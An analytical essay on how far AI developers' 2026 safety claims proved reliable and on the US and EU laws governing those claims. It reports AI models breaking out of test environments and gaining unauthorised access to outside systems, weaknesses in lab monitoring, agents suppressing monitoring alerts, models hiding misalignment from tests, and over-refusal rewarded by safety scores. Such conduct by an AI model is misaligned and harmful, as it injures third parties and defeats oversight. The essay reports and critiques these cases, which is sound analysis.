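In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from one of the private figures that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

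The public sentence honestly summarised Anthropic's best guess, but it misled readers by leaving out how close the guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. Anthropic should have included both. METR had warned in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI could do it alone. Three months later, Anthropic understated this kind of speed-up.

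METR's best guess is that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, but Rodriguez reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check how METR reached its estimate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing the details would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious reason, but it means the public has to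 trust METR instead of Anthropic.

Anthropic's most cautious risk claim has held up well. In May 2025, the company said only that it could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards against helping people with weapons. The research group Epoch AI later concluded that tests of this danger provide limited information and are not strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But it thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding the safeguards. The weakness of the tests did not make Anthropic's claim wrong, because the company had claimed no more than its evidence supported.

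The fact that no catastrophe has followed any of these reports is only weak evidence that their safety claims were right. If five models each carried a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, which would be alarmingly high, there would still be about a 90% chance that none of them did.

### Claims about testing and safeguards

Developers' assurances about their own testing fared worst. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes a lawsuit in which the state's attorney general says OpenAI had earlier assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and with constant oversight. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that this was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that it had made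 "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and that every major AI company had found the same one.

No court has yet decided what OpenAI promised or what it overlooked, but the disclosure shows that its test environment was not isolated, because a model could attack another company from it. Any assurance that OpenAI's controls were strict enough to contain the models it was testing was therefore false, even if everyone who gave it was sincere.

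Anthropic then scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. On July 30 it reported three in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed some transcripts, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains, and in August the company discovered a fourth case. In all four cases, the same outside partner had built the test, and Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected to the open internet.

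In the fourth case, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's computer. Anthropic published a report in February rating the risk of sabotage by that model as very low, and METR agreed in March, but neither knew about the break-in. The rating concerned catastrophes, so the incident doesn't refute it, but it shows that relevant evidence can go unnoticed in a company's files for seven months. Anthropic's own search had missed the incident, and the company found it because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR for an outside investigation.

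Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as severe. The claim that there were only four such cases is much better supported than the earlier claim that there were three, but it still depends on how well one Claude model can recognise another's misconduct.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. The critic Nathan Calvin, whose complaints thezvi reproduces, says the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from this explanation, and Amodei has agreed that it could have handled the matter better. In its September assessment, Anthropic also blamed the models' "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", according to SC Media's *Anthropic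 finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*.

The second explanation is more informative because the first, the configuration error, explains how the models could reach real computers but not why they carried on once there were signs that the computers were real. The first explanation would also have suggested the wrong remedy to legislators, since fixing one partner's settings does nothing about a reckless model in the next badly configured test. In the model's favour, Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task in the January case before it did any harm, and it mostly seems to have believed that the computer it attacked was part of the exercise.

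Safeguards on released models have also failed without their makers noticing. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens conversations, meant to help prevent the misuse of Claude for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Amodei wrote later in the year that Anthropic wants "zero tolerance" for this threat and that its filters are strict enough to annoy biologists. Such strict filters could have coexisted with the gap, because even a filter that blocks too many innocent requests has no effect where it isn't running.

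Monitoring inside the companies has also had weaknesses. METR staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring in March, and METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies, according to METR's *Updates*. Both developers deserve credit for allowing the tests, but users who had heard about "monitoring" beforehand would probably have expected something more dependable.

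In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi recounts that both companies had published further reports of misaligned behaviour by October. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with each major launch, resigned around the same time. He wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and blamed their culture rather than a lack of rules. Robinson knew the evidence behind OpenAI's published claims unusually well, so his judgement deserves more weight than most critics'. But his criticism is general and doesn't identify any particular claim as false.

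### Why an honest claim can be wrong

In a November 2026 post on building safety evaluations, the tests behind most safety claims, Anthropic wrote that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on tests somebody built. It added that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by the journalist Caroline Ryan, summarises the weaknesses that the post describes.

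A safety test may measure the wrong thing. One chatbot might refuse to discuss suicide in all 100 of its conversations with suicidal users, while another responds every time, guiding 95 people towards human help and handling five conversations badly. A test that counts only refusals as safe would give the first chatbot a perfect score and the second a zero, although the first has helped nobody. Anthropic's post describes this mistake and calls declining to engage with a user in crisis "itself, a failure". A developer that used such a test could truthfully report a higher safety score for a new model that had only become less helpful to people in danger.

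Short tests miss harms that build up. A model that handles a first message well may respond badly by the fifth, because people often approach a dangerous request gradually. A teenager's distress may emerge over weeks, so tests of single messages don't resemble the conversations that parents worry about.

The test's design can also change the result. Models may score differently on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, or when the answer options are reordered. Many developers use another AI model to grade the answers, and Anthropic recommends comparing that model's grades with those of human experts. If the grader misses half of the harmful replies, a count of ten means the tested model gave about 20. Repeating the test with the same grader would not reveal the mistake.

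Tests also become less informative as models improve. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have "saturated", meaning models now score close to the maximum. A low score on a hard test is some evidence that a model lacks an ability, but once every new model scores near the top, the test cannot show whether the latest one is slightly or vastly more capable. Anthropic kept its rating for this risk at "low" in August, but with less confidence than before.

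A further problem with tests for misaligned goals is that the model may hide what the testers are looking for. Redwood Research points out that a clean result is reassuring only if the test catches most misaligned models. Developers rarely know what share their tests catch, because measuring it would require models they had already identified as misaligned by some other means.

The limits of safety tests were already known when developers made their claims. Anthropic had written in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that many existing tests were limited as indicators of a model's abilities or safety. It is therefore harder to excuse a confident claim on the grounds that the test later proved weak. A developer that knows its tests' limits can state the relevant one next to each result, instead of in a separate post that few users will read.

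Safety testing can cause harm. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, which developers normally run without the safeguards in the public version. By November Anthropic had temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access and had added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still needed that access. These precautions should make testing safer, but developers can't assume that a model that behaves well without internet access will do the same when it has access.

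### Default trust after 2026

This record offers some support for trusting developers by default. The outside reviewer with the best access agreed every time that the risk was low. Anthropic published its own mistakes, including the fourth incident and the failed classifier, and corrected what it had told Congress. No one has shown that the company lied in its risk reports. Users who trusted Anthropic's overall assessment in February ended up agreeing with METR.

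They agreed with METR partly by luck, however, since METR considered the February evidence on automated research inadequate. In August, readers who trusted the company's wording would have believed that the speed-up was safely below the threshold. The specific reason to doubt this appeared only in the private version. Default trust means believing a claim until contrary evidence appears, so it works poorly when whoever makes the claim controls whether people see that evidence.

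The case for trusting what developers say about their own procedures rests on employees being able to expose a lie. The incidents also show a limit of that case, because no employee could have exposed the January break-in or the gap in the classifier before somebody noticed them.

In the one revision that has been traced, OpenAI weakened or removed 30 of the 32 existing commitments it changed. Those commitments concerned catastrophic risks, so the changes are weak evidence about parental controls in particular. They are still a reason to treat a promise that will matter in three years as a description of policy on the date it was made, unless a contract or a law makes the promise hard to change.

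A developer with fewer known failures may only have disclosed less, so users should not move their trust to it on that basis alone. Zhu could calculate how much Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had left out of their accounts only because those companies had published them. xAI explained nothing, so Zhu could not calculate a silent revision rate for it.

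## What the law requires of safety claims

A company's promise is easier to rely on if breaking it is illegal. American companies must not mislead customers about safety, and they must have evidence for factual claims before advertising them. Since January 2026, California has also penalised false statements about catastrophic risk. But neither American nor European law requires developers to convince the public that a general-purpose model is safe, or to get a regulator's approval before releasing one.

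### Evidence before advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". An advertisement is deceptive if what it says or leaves out would probably mislead customers, as Fair (2000) explains in *Federal Trade Commission Advertising Enforcement*, an outline by the agency's staff. The FTC considers how a reasonable customer would understand the advertisement and whether the misleading point matters to the customer's choice. It does not have to show that the company meant to deceive, so a developer that sincerely believes its safety claim can still break the rule if its tests were poor.

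A seller can also break the law by making a true claim without evidence, as the law review note *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* explains. This rule, called substantiation, comes from a 1972 case about a sunburn treatment that Pfizer had advertised as numbing the nerves in burnt skin. The FTC dismissed the complaint but announced that sellers need a "reasonable basis" for such claims.

The FTC's policy statement (1984) requires a seller to have evidence for a factual claim before the advertisement appears. The FTC reasoned that anyone who makes a factual claim implies that they have grounds for it, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none. A seller that says "tests prove" a claim must have those tests. Otherwise, the evidence it needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the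 cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable.

A developer that advertises alerts to tell parents when a teenager is in danger, but has never tested them, has broken the law even if the alerts turn out to work. The FTC may decide not to sue if later evidence supports the claim, but the developer cannot make up for the missing tests by running them after a complaint.

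The FTC's factors would require strong evidence for this claim. If it is false, a child may die because a parent took the lack of an alert to mean the child was safe. Test conversations are cheap to run, although paying clinicians to write realistic ones would cost much more. The same factors would require hardly any evidence for a claim that a chatbot writes cheerful birthday poems.

The substantiation rule is therefore close to the weaker version of the burden of proof, which bars a company from making a safety claim without adequate evidence. However, the company has to show its evidence to the FTC, not to its customers. The agency asks for the evidence privately and rarely discloses an investigation before finishing it, so a parent may never learn whether a company tested its alerts. Parents cannot sue under the federal law, though many state consumer laws let customers sue.

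### "Built with safety in mind"

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI opens with a screenshot of the company's statement that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind", according to KIOS's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The state's footnote reads "Not so." A court must decide whether the phrase is a factual claim before it can decide who is right. The substantiation rule covers only what the FTC calls "objective assertions". Sellers may still use puffery, which is boasting so vague or exaggerated that reasonable customers do not rely on it, such as "the best coffee in the world".

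On its own, the phrase looks like puffery, because it describes what the builders were thinking about and promises no particular result. Engineers could build a car with safety in mind and still give it weak brakes. But OpenAI used the phrase on a page for parents about parental controls, where a reader could reasonably think the company had tested ChatGPT for teenagers and found it suitable. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing for an earlier model, GPT-4o, to one week in order to launch it a day before a rival model from Google. If that is true, the phrase could be misleading even as a description of the builders' priorities.

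Other statements are easier to test. Florida quotes a company post saying that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which is a claim about the product's effect. OpenAI's August announcement of "stronger built-in safety protections" implies a comparison, presumably with ordinary ChatGPT. Testers could check it by running the same prompts through both versions.

Companies therefore take less legal risk by using a slogan than by publishing a failure rate, although parents learn much more from the failure rate. Courts can reduce this advantage by considering what a slogan implies in context and which known problems the company left out.

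### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, deals with much larger harms. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for legislators, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encouraged 1,000 people to kill themselves in 1,000 separate conversations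 would not meet this definition.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and prevents theft of its models. The law does not specify how strict these measures must be, so a company could apparently satisfy the requirement on outside evaluators by explaining that it uses none.

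Companies can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification for any material change within 30 days. The statute does not expressly require a list of every change, so a company might comply and still leave readers as poorly informed as those in Zhu's study of silent revisions. It also does not forbid a company from dropping an important promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

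A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version.

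SB 53 forbids developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Unlike advertising law, the ban isn't limited to companies that are trying to sell something, so it appears to also cover interviews and research posts.

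The ban does not apply to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely says that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, without asking whether anybody has tested it, acts in good faith but not reasonably, so the exception does not cover the claim. Anthropic's August statement about how far AI had sped up its research would be a harder case. If a court thought the statement was about catastrophic risk, it would have to decide whether Anthropic could reasonably leave out how close its best guess was to the threshold.

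The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and would have required independent audits from 2030. Florida puts OpenAI's value at over $850 billion, so a $1 million fine would be like a $1 fine for someone with $850,000. Several violations would add up, though, and a public finding that a company had lied about a catastrophic risk would probably cost it more than the fine.

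The law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have the power to act. That list does not include outside evaluators, so the law might not have helped the OpenAI researchers who say they lost their jobs for talking to organisations such as METR.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against models that might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to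 have put these in place before releasing the model.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

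The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and the accusation remains unproven.

The dispute is partly about who should bear the consequences of an unclear promise. In contract cases, courts often interpret ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it. Developers would have a reason to write clearly if courts treated safety frameworks the same way, but a reason to write vaguely if courts accepted any plausible interpretation.

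Good faith might not protect OpenAI if its interpretation were wrong. The statute's good-faith exception covers false statements but not the duty to comply with the framework, so a company that honestly misread its own rules could still have broken them.

### New York and the European Union

New York has also passed safety and transparency requirements for the most advanced models, as Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentions. They take effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to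 California's law. The amended version drops the ban and reduces the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

The European Union asks developers for more evidence, but mainly for officials to read. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including by fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that give the Commission misleading information can face the same fines.

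The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs its safety chapter writes a framework and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. Much like a safety case, the report has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Developers have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They do not have to wait for the Commission to accept their reasoning before releasing a model.

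California's law mostly requires candour towards the public, while the EU's mostly requires developers to give evidence to a regulator. EU consumer law also bans misleading advertising, and courts or authorities can order a seller to provide evidence for its factual claims.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

At least eleven American states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026. No court is reported to have found any of the statements challenged in these lawsuits deceptive.

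Florida sued first, on June 1, naming five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally. The state's Attorney General alleges that they falsely assured people that ChatGPT was safe, could carry out complex tasks and went through adequate safety testing. The state relies on its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and also accuses OpenAI of negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and creating a public nuisance. It seeks damages, the surrender of profits, a permanent order against the alleged practices, and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The maximum penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. For example, it would be $1 billion if the court counted 100,000 misled users, but $300,000 if it counted 30 advertisements.

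OpenAI answered that it had "industry leading" protections for minors, including a more protective version of ChatGPT, parental controls and a tool that predicts users' ages. A federal judge later sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary order with much broader effects. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the order would stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. It would also forbid the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and require it to warn that ChatGPT is unsafe. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional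 safeguards. No ruling has been reported. If the court granted the request in full, OpenAI would bear the stronger version of the burden of proof without a new law.

Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits on October 14, alleging that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults in violation of state consumer protection laws. These laws generally let courts order changes and impose penalties. According to the television station KSAT, Iowa says that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and pretends to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Arizona says that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

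OpenAI responded that it had built in protections for teenagers, who on average spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. This average is a poor measure of how much the teenagers most at risk use it. If 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for five minutes a day and one used it for ten hours, the average would be about 11 minutes.

California's lawsuit, filed on November 16, is mostly about how OpenAI develops and tests its models rather than how it advertises to families. The state alleges that the company made deceptive promises about safety and security, including the assurances of strict testing it gave before its models attacked Hugging Face. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that harms or endangers the community. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports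 that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI says California appears to be singling it out over a problem the whole industry shares.

Oregon sued OpenAI the next day, alleging that the company misrepresented ChatGPT as safe for children. KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* reports that the state seeks stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion in damages under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act. Unlike Florida's June complaint, Oregon's covers ChatGPT for Teens. It alleges that users can easily bypass the product's safeguards and that the product failed to alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI said it would continue to work with experts on additional safeguards and that it wanted rules for the whole industry and "not just one company".

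States suing for deception have an advantage over injured families. A state can often win by showing that a statement was likely to mislead people, whereas a family usually has to show that the chatbot contributed to a particular death. Oregon's Attorney General said that no specific incident in the state had led to the lawsuit. The nuisance claims could also help people who never saw an OpenAI advertisement, such as those whose computer systems its models might attack.

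In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. If OpenAI settles too, parents may get better alerts from ChatGPT, but the settlement could leave undecided whether OpenAI deceived anyone. Developers may then learn little about which safety claims are lawful.

### Does punishing false claims reward silence?

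*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the objection that the safest way for a company to avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk is to say nothing about it. Critics of advertising law similarly worry that strict demands for evidence can keep useful claims from reaching people. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* argues that cereal advertisements taught the public useful facts about food and health, and would have done little harm if the claims had been wrong.

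The cereal example does not apply well to AI, because false reassurance about a biological weapon could do enormous harm. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their risk assessments, which limits what they can withhold. Its exception protects reasonable mistakes, and its fines are probably too small to frighten the largest companies. The objection is stronger for voluntary statements. A cautious lawyer might well advise a scientist not to discuss a worrying result in an interview, or a company not to publish a result it is free to withhold.

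The states' lawsuits provide better evidence for the objection than SB 53 does, because they use OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Florida uses public warnings by Altman and other technology leaders to argue that OpenAI provides a service "without fully knowing how it works". It also cites the company's statements about human extinction to support its claim that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits. California cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that its AI agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

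Courts should still be able to use such admissions, because otherwise a company could protect itself from liability for a danger just by announcing it. But courts could reduce penalties for companies that disclose problems promptly, and legislators could require the same disclosures from every large developer, so that keeping quiet would be illegal too. Even now, silence does not always help a company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the state complains that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about its incidents.

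### What the law leaves out

Under current law in the United States and the European Union, developers have no general duty to convince the public that their models are safe. A company that makes a true and well-supported safety claim does not break the law if nobody believes it. The public also has no legal right to vote on whether a model is released.

The largest gap in American law concerns everyday harms. SB 53's reports cover only catastrophic risks, so a developer that never mentions teenagers in its advertising does not have to publish how its model responds to teenagers who are suicidal. The developer may still have duties to take reasonable care and to warn users of known dangers, but courts usually enforce these after someone has been harmed. Google, responding to a lawsuit over the suicide of a man who had become attached to its Gemini chatbot, said that its models "generally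 perform well" in such conversations but are "not perfect". Users need that information, preferably with a failure rate, before they start confiding in a chatbot.

Voluntary promises can fill some of the gap. If a company falsely told customers that it had hired an outside auditor under the White House accord, the FTC could treat the statement as deception. A company that makes no such promise does not face that risk.

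The Yale law professor Jack Balkin has proposed duties that would not depend on what a company advertises. In his 2016 article *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, he compared online companies to doctors and lawyers, who are fiduciaries and so must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. Clients have to reveal private facts to them, know much less than they do and cannot easily check their work. Balkin argued that many people depend on technology companies in a similar way, so the companies should owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. These duties would be narrower than a doctor's. Companies could still make money from their users, but they could not invite people's trust and then use it against them.

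The proposal fits chatbots even better than the search engines and social networks Balkin was writing about, because teenagers tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell only a doctor. A duty of loyalty could forbid a developer from prolonging a distressed user's conversation for profit, which is close to one of the orders Florida wants. It could also require the developer to tell parents that its alerts often fail, even if the developer had never advertised them, since fiduciaries generally have to disclose important facts their clients need.

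Lina Khan, who later led the FTC, and the law professor David Pozen objected in 2019 that such companies already owe loyalty to their shareholders. Doctors do not usually profit when their patients get worse, but a company that earns more when people stay online may profit from a habit that harms them. The law could put users first when these interests conflict, since directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money. But a court would have to decide how much of the company's business model is compatible with loyalty to users. OpenAI's main business is already a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against the public good, but only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance.

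A fiduciary duty to users would also not protect a classmate whom a user might attack. In a 2017 article, Balkin therefore argued that companies using algorithms have a separate duty not to shift the harms of their activities onto the public, and compared those harms to pollution. Florida and California make a related argument when they call OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance.
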